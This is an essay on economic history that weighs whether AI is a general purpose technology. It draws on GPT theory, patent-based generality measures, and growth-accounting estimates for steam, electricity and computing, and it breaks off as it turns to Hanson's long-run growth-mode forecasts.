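The prediction that the whole economy will slow down and then speed up came from later models, not the 1995 one. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that companies were buying so many computers while productivity grew so slowly. The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1990 that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity, and theorists set out to explain how a great invention could have disappointing effects at first.

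*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) presents a model in which a new general purpose technology does little for the economy until companies have developed enough complementary inputs. While they invest in those inputs, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth then picks up and continues until the next general purpose technology arrives and the cycle begins again. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996), industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of smaller slumps and recoveries before a period of sustained growth.

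According to the IMF (2025), AI had contributed only modestly to productivity by December 2025, and some people were already talking of an AI "productivity paradox". Someone who believes the early models can still expect a boom, because in those models a general purpose technology causes a slump first.

The slump depends on some unrealistic assumptions, which Clifford Bekar, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey list in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The early models assume that only one general purpose technology is in use at a time, that everybody recognises it when it arrives and can work out what it will be worth over its whole life, and that the inventions that depend on it are substitutes for each other. In reality, electricity was used alongside the railway and the car, few people could tell what computers would become, and many inventions that use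 electricity complement each other or are unrelated.

The assumption of one technology at a time probably matters most. Suppose that every general purpose technology lowers growth by 1 percentage point in its first decade and raises it by 3 points in its second. If a new one arrives every fifty years, the slump and the boom are both easy to see. If one arrives every ten years, each slump coincides with the previous technology's boom, so growth stays 2 points higher than it would be without them and no cycle is visible.

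Later models produce roughly this result. In Carlaw and Lipsey's 2011 model, some people do basic research that may lead to new general purpose technologies, others develop uses for them, and others produce goods. Several technologies exist at once, nobody can foresee how they will develop, and a promising one may fail. In many simulations, Carlaw and Lipsey found no consistent link between the arrival of a general purpose technology and a change in growth. The exceptions came when several arrived together or when one was unusually powerful, as Bekar and colleagues think electricity probably was. Measured total factor productivity did not follow changes in technology either.

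When Carlaw and Lipsey stopped new general purpose technologies from arriving in these simulations, growth gradually slowed and then ended, because people ran out of profitable ways to use the old ones. A new general purpose technology can therefore keep growth going without speeding it up. If AI is like this, growth in the 2030s might look much like growth in the 2000s, but it would have been lower without AI.

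Bekar and his co-authors are defending their own work here, since Carlaw and Lipsey built the model that comes out best. That model also has more parts than the early ones, so it can fit more kinds of history. But their criticism can hold even if they are wrong about their own model. If the slump appears only under assumptions that nobody believes, weak productivity figures are no evidence that a boom is coming, because one would expect them early in the life of a great technology and also if the technology were a disappointment.

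### Cotton gins and felt-tipped pens

Economists have to agree on what a general purpose technology is before they can test whether AI is one. Bekar and his co-authors list six characteristics and illustrate them with electricity and the three-masted sailing ship.

| Characteristic | Electricity | Three-masted ship |
|---|---|---|
| It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies | Generators, transformers, transmission lines | Hulls, rigging, navigation, marine insurance |
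| It makes many further inventions possible | Motors on individual machines, household appliances, computers | New kinds of port, warehouse and company for ocean trade |
| Some of those inventions change the economy, politics and society | The assembly line, which led to cheap cars and suburbs | Global trade and European colonial rule |
| It has no close substitutes | Nothing else can run a computer | Nothing else could carry trade across oceans until the iron steamship |
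| It has a wide array of applications | Lighting, power, communication | Freight, passengers, war, messages, exploration |
| It starts out crude and becomes more complex | Two centuries of experiments before the telegraph | Centuries of earlier ships, including the Portuguese caravel |

The list deliberately does not include an effect on economic growth. Some economists, such as Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, reserve the term for inventions important enough to have a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and his co-authors reply that this makes it impossible to find out whether general purpose technologies affect growth, because the definition excludes any that do not. They give the laser as an example of a technology that would be excluded. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, often for things they could not do otherwise, but lasers fitted easily into the existing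 economy and had none of the disruptive effects that electricity had.

Alexander Field, an economic historian, doubts that "general purpose technology" is a useful category, because narrow inventions can matter more than general ones. In a 2011 book he pointed out that the cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibres from seeds, had a single purpose and arguably had large effects on productivity and much else. The felt-tipped pen is useful in every office, school and factory, but it is only a slight improvement on other pens.

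Bekar and his co-authors answer half of this objection well. Felt-tipped pens fail the fourth test because there are plenty of other things to write with. They agree with Field about the cotton gin, since their theory allows a technology with one purpose to have the same effects as a general one. This is quite a large concession, because it means that a list of general purpose technologies is not a list of the most important inventions.

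The fourth test, that a technology has no close substitutes, is also hard to apply. Bekar and his co-authors count the railway as a general purpose technology, although canals and coastal ships could carry much of the same freight. Whether something has a close substitute depends on how narrowly one describes the job. Few things could replace a railway for taking fresh milk to a city overnight, but there were several ways to move coal. Similarly, a person can do AI's job if it is drafting one letter or answering a customer's question, but not if it is drafting a million different letters by tomorrow. Whether AI passes the test therefore depends on the job, and on whether a human worker counts as a substitute for a machine.

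Field also objects that steam, electricity and computers may not have enough in common to be worth grouping together. Bekar and his co-authors compare the category to "monopoly", which economists apply to companies that differ in almost every other way. But "monopoly" is useful because economists can use it to predict that such a company will tend to charge more than a company with many competitors. Bekar and his co-authors say themselves that being a general purpose technology implies no particular effect on growth. They defend the category mainly as a way for theorists to include technology in models of growth, and accept that it may not be useful to historians. Someone using it to forecast the effects of AI is in a position more like the historian's.

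Field also complained that economists were wrong to treat the dynamo as the decisive invention in the history of electricity, since engineers had been working on dynamos for decades and commercial power depended on the steam turbine. Bekar and his co-authors largely accept this. They now say that the general purpose technology was the whole body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute electricity, which grew slowly and has no definite starting date. This may be better history, but without a starting date it is harder to compare how long technologies took to affect productivity.

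The same goes for recognising a general purpose technology. In their view, the computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, and people can reasonably disagree about when it changed. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right characteristics but have never become efficient enough to spread. Calling a young technology "general purpose" therefore means predicting that it will turn out like the computer rather than the fuel cell.

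### Searching the patent records

Some economists turned to patents for a test that relied less on judgement. Applicants for an American patent have to disclose the earlier work they know of, and an examiner then decides which earlier patents the new one should cite. If patents in many different fields cite an invention, it is probably fairly general.

Trajtenberg, Rebecca Henderson and Adam Jaffe turned this into a *generality index*. They took all the later patents that cite an invention, worked out what share came from each class of technology, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from one:

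G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose half of the citations come from chemistry, 30 per cent from mechanical engineering and 20 per cent from medicine. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the index is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The index would be 0 if every citation came from chemistry and 0.99 if they were spread evenly over a hundred classes.

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (where "GPT" means general purpose technology), explain two of the index's weaknesses. It is too low for patents with few citations, because a patent that only three others have cited cannot have citations from more than three classes. They correct for this by multiplying the index by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. A score of 0.62 based on ten citations becomes 0.69. But the corrected figure is unreliable when N is small. A patent with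 two citations, from two different classes, scores 0.5 before the correction and 1, the maximum, after it.

The index also treats all classes as equally different from one another. The American patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes, while some branches of physics have only one. A patent cited equally often by patents in four neighbouring chemistry classes scores 0.75, but it would score 0 if the office had put those four into a single class.

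Hall and Trajtenberg examined the 780 most cited of the nearly three million patents the United States granted between 1967 and 1999. When they ranked these by generality alone, chemical patents tended to come out on top, and the different measures they tried gave contradictory results. They then kept only the patents in the top fifth on all three of these measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents that cited them, and the growth of their patent class over the next five years. Twenty patents remained, eighteen of them in information and communication technology, mostly software and internet commerce.

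They called this a qualified success, and the result agrees with what most economists would have said about the 1980s and 1990s. But they also relied on that agreement to judge the combined measure better than the simple one. A researcher with no opinion about computers might have stopped at the first ranking and concluded that chemistry was the general purpose technology of the period.

Electricity was a harder case for the method. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied patents held by publicly traded American companies in the 1920s and the citations those patents received between 1976 and 2002. Electrical patents had lower generality scores than other patents, received fewer citations on average, and were cited sooner. They concluded in 2004 that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general purpose technology.

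This conclusion would be odd, and the measure is probably at fault. As Bekar and his co-authors point out, patent citations are a legal record of what an inventor can claim, not a list of everything an invention needs to work. Inventors who patented radios or electron microscopes had no reason to cite a patent on electric power. People also mention a technology less as it becomes more common. Factory owners who rearranged their machines after installing electric motors usually had nothing to patent. One of the most general patents on Moser and Nicholas's list was for an electric contact, but it was counted under chemistry because the invention lay in the contact's alloy.

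Citations can miss a patent's use of electrical technology. A 1960 patent for a tape recorder, for example, cites only communications and mechanical patents, although the machine it describes is full of electrical parts. In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, Petralia (2017) therefore searched the text of American patents for words to do with electricity. In 1850 such words appeared in less than 5 per cent of the classes outside electrical technology, and by the end of the 1930s they appeared in more than 80 per cent. Electrical inventions also grew from about 1 per cent of all patents in 1850 to almost 10 per cent in 1930. By the early 1920s, patents combined electrical classes with a wider range of other classes than they did mechanical or chemical classes.

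Petralia's evidence is much more convincing about electricity, though here the word search probably errs in the opposite direction, by counting too many patents. A patent for a pump that could run by hand or by electric motor would presumably count as a user of electricity. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) found a clear effect on energy productivity in the branches of Swedish industry that used electricity in several ways. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, found no general productivity boost from electric power in manufacturing in five countries, and doubted that the theory was very useful.

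Bekar and his co-authors reject both Moser and Nicholas's conclusion and Ristuccia and Solomou's. They argue that growth figures are irrelevant because the definition of a general purpose technology doesn't require any effect on growth, and that patents can help to prove that something is a general purpose technology but can never prove that it isn't. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper, finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one proves nothing, because one might have looked in the wrong place.

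The argument is logically correct, but it would make "general purpose technology" a label that a technology could gain and hardly ever lose. The argument does allow some ways to lose it. People can list all the uses of a felt-tipped pen and show that each has a substitute, and a claim becomes dubious if nobody can find evidence for all six characteristics. Still, defenders of the theory accepted the result when electricity passed a test and blamed the test when it failed.

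Electricity is so widely used that when it scores poorly on a test of generality, it is reasonable to blame the test. In effect, economists are using electricity to check their tests. But a test that gave every technology a high score would also pass this check, so a good test should also give low scores to technologies that people agree are narrow. The comparison with mechanical and chemical patents only partly shows that existing tests do this. Without such evidence, a high score for a new technology such as AI means little.

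### AI as light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Klinger and colleagues tested whether deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that most recent AI uses, is a general purpose technology. They selected some 134,000 papers on computer science and machine learning from about 1.3 million on a popular scientific preprint website, then used an algorithm that detects clusters of related words to identify those on deep learning. The deep learning papers had multiplied quickly, spread to new fields, and made an impact there, which met all three of the study's criteria.

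The papers came from the computer science part of the site, so a technique could reach "new fields" by spreading from one branch of computer science to another. The result is evidence that deep learning was a general technique for researchers by 2018, but it doesn't show that shops, hospitals or farms, the industries in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, were making anything with it. A technique for managing databases might also spread quickly through computer science and barely affect anyone else.

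Martin Baily and Aidan Kane of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and David Byrne and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve Board studied generative AI, a later kind of AI that produces text, computer code or images. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), they examined the economy more broadly and asked whether generative AI most resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope.

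Light bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, and output per hour rose as more employers installed them. Once everyone had them, the gain remained, but growth returned to its earlier rate. The dynamo is an example of a general purpose technology. It first saved factories energy, then let them arrange their machines more flexibly. It also kept improving, so new gains began before earlier ones had ended. The compound microscope made research more productive. Economists call such a technology an *invention of a method of invention*, and it can raise growth for much longer because it helps people make later discoveries sooner.

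The differences add up over time. Suppose that output per hour normally grows by 2 per cent a year, and that each invention raises this to 2.5 per cent while its effect lasts. A light bulb whose effect lasts ten years leaves output per hour about 5 per cent higher than it would have been. A dynamo that sets off three such periods in a row leaves it about 16 per cent higher. A microscope that keeps growth at 2.5 per cent for fifty years leaves it about 28 per cent higher, and the gap is still widening.

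Baily and his co-authors conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. To test whether it is a dynamo, they looked for signs of the three features in the usual definition of a general purpose technology. To test whether it is a microscope, they examined patents, what companies told investors in earnings calls, and the topics people asked AI systems about. They also drew on case studies of finance, health care, the information industry and electricity generation.

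In the studies they cite, call-centre workers with an AI assistant were 14 per cent more productive and programmers finished tasks 56 per cent faster. But in a 2025 McKinsey survey, more than 80 per cent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. They caution that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies, and that generative AI may turn out to be no more important than earlier information technology whose effects are already part of the historical trend.

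The phrase "general purpose technology" calls to mind steam and electricity, and economists who use it narrowly count only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. But Baily and his co-authors list sixteen, adapted from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. Their list begins with the domestication of plants and includes lean production, the Japanese system of manufacturing with very little stock. Lean production was useful to many factories, but its effect was much smaller than that of farming. If AI belongs on this list, a forecaster can infer that it will have many uses, but can infer almost nothing about how large its effect will be.

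The label also doesn't fix a starting date. Five earlier studies cited by Baily and his co-authors examined whether machine learning, the broader family that includes deep learning, was a general purpose technology. Klinger and his co-authors asked the same question about deep learning, and Baily and his co-authors asked it about generative AI. Someone who takes machine learning to be the relevant technology would date its start decades earlier than someone who chooses generative AI. Bekar and his co-authors define a general purpose technology in a way that counts a closely related group of technologies as one, so one could even treat all three as late stages of the computer, which is close to how Perez sees AI. The tests cannot settle which view is right, because a late stage of the computer could pass every one of them.

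### Policies the model supports

For governments that accept the label, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model supports paying for improvements whose benefits go mostly to other people, such as basic research that any company can use. It also supports helping users, for example by training workers or paying for trials in hospitals, since their investments are as likely to fall short as the maker's. Finally, it supports helping people coordinate by agreeing on standards or promising to buy a product before it exists.

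For AI, the case for helping users currently looks stronger than the case for helping the companies that make the models. Large technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so they evidently expect to profit. A hospital that works out how to reorganise its wards around AI has no such prospect, and other hospitals can copy it for free. The technology companies' spending could still be below the ideal amount, which in the economic model depends on the total benefits of the investment.

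The model does not justify lighter regulation, because it includes benefits to outsiders but leaves out harms to them. In the first example, the better motor cost 20 and brought total benefits of 30. If it had also caused accidents that cost bystanders 15, the net benefit would have been 15, less than the motor's cost, and the maker would have been right not to build it. Whether AI gets too little or too much investment therefore depends on how large its harms are. Its status as a general purpose technology does not settle this, although a technology that many industries use can also do harm in many places.

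The idea of a race between countries also comes from outside the model, which has no countries and no prize for finishing first. If anything, its spillovers make a race less urgent, because users in one country can benefit from a motor developed in another. Klinger and his co-authors note that talk of a global AI race implies that countries with strong AI industries will dominate more markets.

They found that competitive centres of deep learning research tended to be in regions with both research and related industries. They also found that the geography of this research was unstable at first and then settled down, which suggested to them that the chance for new regions to become research centres might be closing. A government that wants a leading AI research cluster might reasonably take this as a reason to act soon. But these findings are about where people do the research, and most of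 the gains in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model go to the industries that use the results, which can be anywhere.

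## Growth accounting of steam, electricity and computers

People who agree that AI is a general purpose technology can still disagree about how much it will add to growth. Economic historians have estimated how much steam, electricity and computers added using growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the parts due to labour, capital and total factor productivity. Many of their estimates are surprisingly small. Steam, for example, added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, when the Industrial Revolution was more than half over.

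### Measuring one technology

The basic formula is:

ΔY/Y = a × ΔK/K + (1 − a) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

*Y* stands for output, *K* for capital, *L* for labour and *A* for total factor productivity. ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output. The weight *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and workers get the rest. Economists who use these shares as weights assume that competition makes companies pay for each input roughly what it adds to output.

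Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and that the owners of capital receive 30 per cent of national income. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used an extended version of the formula to isolate a single technology's contribution to growth. Part of that contribution comes from rising productivity in the industry that produces the technology. If the industry makes up 1 per cent of output and becomes 5 per cent more productive each year, it adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Between 1899 and 1929, American electricity companies produced 0.9 per cent of output and their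 total factor productivity grew by 5.3 per cent a year, which also added 0.05 points. Twenty years at that pace would make the economy about 1 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

Another part of the growth comes from businesses buying the new equipment. Economists estimate this part by multiplying the growth rate of the stock of equipment by the share of national income that its owners earn from it. American businesses increased their stock of computer hardware by 28.8 per cent a year between 1974 and 1990, but income from it was only 1 per cent of national income, so the hardware added about 0.29 percentage points a year to growth.

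Finally, the formula can include spillovers, the productivity gains that users get without paying the equipment's makers or owners for them. For instance, a factory manager who installs electric motors may find a better way to arrange the machines. Economists have to estimate spillovers separately and often can't.

A new technology can therefore improve very quickly and still add little to growth while it is a small part of the economy.

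### A slower Industrial Revolution

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published pioneering estimates of British growth in 1962. They concluded that output per head began to rise quickly after about 1785, and Charles Feinstein relied on their figures for his 1981 growth accounts. Crafts challenged their estimates in a 1985 book and, with Knick Harley, in a 1992 article. The main problem was the price index Deane and Cole used to adjust national income for changing prices. If an index falls faster than prices did, output seems to grow faster than it did. Crafts and Harley thought the index was unsuitable and that Deane and Cole had greatly overestimated growth in the early nineteenth century. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues built new estimates from output data and found that growth in the first three decades of that century was even a little slower than Crafts and Harley had thought.

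*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares the old and new estimates, in per cent a year.

| Period | Output growth, old | Output growth, new | Total factor productivity growth, old | Total factor productivity growth, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 0.85 until 1780, then 1.48 | 0.2 | 0.05 until 1780, then 0.27 |
| 1800–30 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
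| 1830–60 (new: to 1856) | 2.5 | 2.36 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

The estimates changed most for 1800–30. If total factor productivity had grown by 1.3 per cent a year, Britain could have produced 47 per cent more in 1830 than in 1800 with the same labour and capital. At 0.19 per cent a year, it could have produced only 6 per cent more.

Between 1760 and 1831, Britain's output per head rose by 87 per cent on Deane and Cole's figures but by 29 per cent on Crafts's (Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). Estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century had hardly changed, so slower growth meant that the economy must have been larger in 1760. By Wrigley's calculation, it was about 60 per cent larger than Deane and Cole supposed. Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours therefore opened up before the Industrial Revolution.

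Evidence from wages, rents and returns to capital also supports the revision. If an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody must be earning more, so economists can use these earnings to estimate total factor productivity growth. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* applies this method to the period from 1770 to 1860 and finds relatively slow growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800.

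The revision lowered estimates of productivity growth in industry too far. Researchers later found that more British people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than previously thought. Fewer workers must therefore have moved into industry afterwards, so productivity must have risen more to account for the growth in output. Crafts raised his estimate accordingly in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, though it remained below estimates from before the 1980s.

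In the early eighteenth century, wages came under pressure whenever the population grew by more than about 0.5 per cent a year, according to Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*. Population growth rose to 1.4 per cent a year during the Industrial Revolution, so even slow growth in income per person was an achievement.

### Steam after 1830

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830 British industry had 165,000 horsepower of steam power, no more than its water power. Steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never invented his engine.

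*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) calculates how many percentage points steam added to annual growth in output per worker over a century and a half. The figures exclude spillovers.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
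| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about a century after Watt's patent, and railways accounted for most of the contribution at that point. Watt's low-pressure engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. The fuel savings made power cheaper for factories, railways and ships.

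These figures fit badly with Schwab's first industrial revolution, which he associates with steam and railways and dates from about 1760 to 1840. By Crafts's estimates, steam did almost nothing for productivity until about 1830 and had its largest effect after 1840.

Other technologies contributed more than steam to productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technological change, including the new equipment it brought, accounted for the whole acceleration in labour productivity, although steam's part was small and late. The obvious candidates for the rest are the textile machines of the eighteenth century, which their inventors designed for other sources of power.

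### Comparing steam with electricity and computers

Crafts's 2001 paper compares steam in Britain with electricity and computing in the United States, which led the world economy by then. Computing includes software and communications equipment. The steam figures differ slightly from the later ones because they exclude ships and cover different periods.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to growth a year | Share of growth in output per person |
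|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| Steam | 1800–30 | 0.012 | 2% |
| Steam | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1919–29 only | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Computing | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Computing added far more to growth than steam did at a similar stage, and at least as much as electricity. Economists had spent years asking why computers did so little for productivity, but Crafts thought the real puzzle was why they had expected more so soon.

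The best decade for electricity was the 1920s. David and Wright (1999) showed in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the previous decade. Such a broad surge is unlikely to have come from unrelated inventions that happened to arrive in the same decade.

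David and Wright give two main causes. The first was electrification. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Owners increasingly gave each machine its own motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. The second was a separate change in the labour market. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring and kept workers longer.

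Crafts's figure for electricity's contribution in the 1920s depends on how much of the productivity surge is credited to electric motors. David and Wright found that productivity growth increased more in industries that adopted individual motors more widely, and from this they calculated that the motors added 2.4 points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so Crafts included a spillover of 0.7 points for the economy as a whole. Without it, electricity's contribution falls from 0.98 points to about 0.3.

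The 0.7 figure is uncertain because the industries that installed the most motors may also have been those that changed their hiring the most, or that copied Henry Ford's assembly line. If half of the spillover came from such changes, electricity's total for the 1920s would be about 0.63 points, below computing's figure for 1974–90.

Evidence from Britain also suggests that electricity alone was not enough to produce the American productivity surge. British factories electrified later than American ones but had largely caught up by the end of the 1930s. Their total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, still far below the American rate. David and Wright think American high schools helped by supplying workers who could learn new routines, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them.

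Ristuccia and Solomou found no general boost from electric power across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and the gains varied widely between countries and industries. David and Wright took the British figures as a sign that electrification had similar effects in Britain and the United States. Both studies can be right if electrification made large gains possible and local conditions determined who got them. In that case, a government that wants the American result from AI would learn little from how quickly its companies are adopting the technology. It would do better to ask what American factories had in the 1920s that British ones lacked.

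### What growth accounting leaves out

The early data are weak. Nobody collected reliable figures on British steam power between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when factory inspectors' returns began. Estimates of working hours are worse. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth thinks British people worked much longer hours in 1800 than in 1760, and if he is right, output per hour fell during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. For electricity, Crafts had to use 1925 capital shares for the whole period from 1899, which overstates electricity's contribution before the 1920s.

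The main result for steam before 1830 probably holds despite the weak data, because the estimated contribution is so small. Even if Crafts had missed nine-tenths of steam's effect, its true contribution in 1800–30 would have been about 0.2 percentage points a year.

Spillovers are a more serious problem. Water-powered factories had to be beside a suitable river, but steam let their owners move. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's *A General Purpose Technology at Work* examines how the Corliss engine, an efficient American steam engine, contributed to the growth of industry and cities in the late nineteenth century. Factories that cluster in a city share suppliers and skilled workers and learn from one another, but the formula does not assign any of these gains to steam.

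Crafts tried to set an upper limit on steam's contribution to growth in 1780–1860 by attributing to steam all the total factor productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron, the industries that used it heavily. This added only 0.22 percentage points a year, not enough to match computing's contribution before 1995. But the limit does not cover the late nineteenth century, when steam was more widespread and its spillovers were probably larger. The figures for computing also leave out spillovers, so nobody knows which technology's contribution would rise more if economists could measure them.

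New and improved goods cause another kind of undercounting. If a computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, its price has in effect halved. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but nobody has done the same for steam engines or electrical machinery. Crafts estimated that the adjustment raised computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. Without the adjustment, the figure for 1974–90 would be about 0.5, slightly below electricity's 0.56 for 1899–1929.

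Price changes are even harder to measure for goods that did not exist before. Nobody could buy a railway ticket from Liverpool to Manchester in 1820, so statisticians have no earlier fare to compare with the fare in 1830. Free AI services pose a similar problem, because useful advice from a chatbot adds almost nothing to measured output when the user doesn't pay for it.

The totals also depend on what would have happened without the technology. Businesses that bought steam engines would otherwise have invested at least some of the money elsewhere, so Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, thought that only the productivity gains should count, not the extra equipment. With the figures in Crafts's 2004 comparison, this rule cuts steam's contribution in 1850–70 from 0.41 points to 0.21 and computing's in 1974–90 from 0.68 to 0.27, which leaves computing ahead by much less.

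Estimates of a technology's contribution to growth depend on what is counted as part of it. In a draft of the steam paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), steam's contribution for 1870–1910 was 0.21 percentage points, or 0.31 with steamships included. Anyone measuring AI's contribution will have to decide whether to include data centres and chips.

### Was there an Industrial Revolution?

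Crafts, the leading gradualist, thinks the phrase "industrial revolution" is useful as a metaphor but misleading if people take it literally, because growth hardly sped up between 1760 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution. Crafts also rejects Walt Rostow's idea of a "take-off", in which investment and growth surged within a few decades.

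For gradualists, a later revolution does not have to begin with a jump in productivity, because the first one didn't. On this view, the lack of a jump does not count against Schwab's fourth revolution, but a jump cannot be used to date its start either. The British figures in Crafts's 2019 paper also do not show one surge for each numbered revolution. Total factor productivity growth peaked twice, at 1.34 per cent a year in 1856–73 and 2.44 per cent in 1950–73. In 2007–16, when Schwab's fourth revolution should have been well under way, productivity fell by 0.29 per cent a year. The financial crisis probably explains some of that fall, and part of the post-war peak came from catching up with the United States, so one country's record is not enough to determine how many revolutions there were.

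Berg and Hudson object that national averages hide the change. If a region with 5 per cent of national output grows by 8 per cent a year while the rest of the country grows by 1 per cent, national growth is only 1.35 per cent, even though life in that region is changing radically. Lancashire was such a region, with 66 per cent of Britain's cotton spindles in 1850. They also stress changes in who worked and how, especially among women and children, whose work the records often missed.

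On this view, anyone looking for a second, third or fourth revolution should study particular places and occupations. AI could cause a revolution in a town that depends on call centres while barely changing national productivity. But almost every decade has some region or trade in upheaval, so counting local changes alone would give far more than four revolutions. There would also have to be some reason to think the changes would spread, as Lancashire's did.

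The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the important change was in the source of growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, economies grew mainly through wider markets and a finer division of labour, and inventions were too rare to affect overall growth. Afterwards, economies grew mainly through technology. In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr (2021) writes that the period changed economic history more than anything since the invention of farming.

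Mokyr's position is compatible with Crafts's figures. A source of growth can be new and still small, and Mokyr attributes much of Britain's lead to highly skilled craftsmen, who may have been about 2 per cent of the workforce. But his position casts doubt on the numbering of later industrial revolutions. Electricity and computers came from an economy that already grew through invention, so they would not count as events of the same kind. AI might count if it took over much of the work of inventing, since that would change the source of growth again.

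Patrick O'Brien accepts that British growth accelerated but thinks historians have exaggerated its importance for the world. His *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* describes a long process in which farming, coal, naval power and foreign trade first made sustained growth possible, and new technology then achieved it. Some of that technology came from abroad. Lancashire's cotton industry used dyeing and printing skills from India and the Ottoman Empire, as well as raw cotton that enslaved people grew in the Americas. A scheme that starts with British machines in 1760 leaves out much of what those machines depended on.

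### Gordon's case for the second revolution

Gordon argues that the second of several industrial revolutions mattered most. Its main inventions included electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor toilets. He credits them and their offshoots with some eighty years of fairly rapid American productivity growth, from about 1890 to 1972. Computers revived this growth for only about eight years, from 1996 to 2004.

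He also asks readers to choose between two packages. One has running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but nothing newer. The other has everything invented up to 2012, but no running water or toilets. Most people would choose the first. This is good evidence that plumbing is valuable, but the comparison is lopsided because it sets one of the great achievements of the second revolution against only ten years of the third.

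Crafts found that computing added 1.86 points a year in 1996–2000, while electricity never added more than 0.98. This need not contradict Gordon, because Crafts measured single technologies over a few decades and Gordon's claim is about a whole group of inventions over most of a century. An invention that adds 1 point a year for eighty years makes the economy about 120 per cent larger, while one that adds 1.86 points for eight years makes it about 16 per cent larger. Official figures probably missed much of the benefit of both clean water and the internet, so undercounting does not clearly favour either Crafts or Gordon.

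The ranking depends on how one groups inventions. Cars, chemicals and plumbing did not need electric power to get started, and if each counted separately, the second revolution would look less impressive. Gordon includes AI in the third revolution, so if AI raises productivity a great deal, he would have to rank that revolution higher but would not need to add a fourth.

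## Long-run growth data and forecasts of explosive growth

The growth accounts for steam and electricity cover a century or two in a few countries. Forecasters who ask whether AI could change the pace of growth use much longer records, some going back two million years. They treat the eras in these records as a series and try to predict the next era.

### How Hanson timed the next growth mode

Robin Hanson's paper on growth modes, which the White House Council of Economic Advisers has since cited, went through several versions. The May 2000 version used 54 estimates of world output. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of the period they cover, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, using a rule that links income per person to population growth. The ancient output figures are therefore adjusted population figures.

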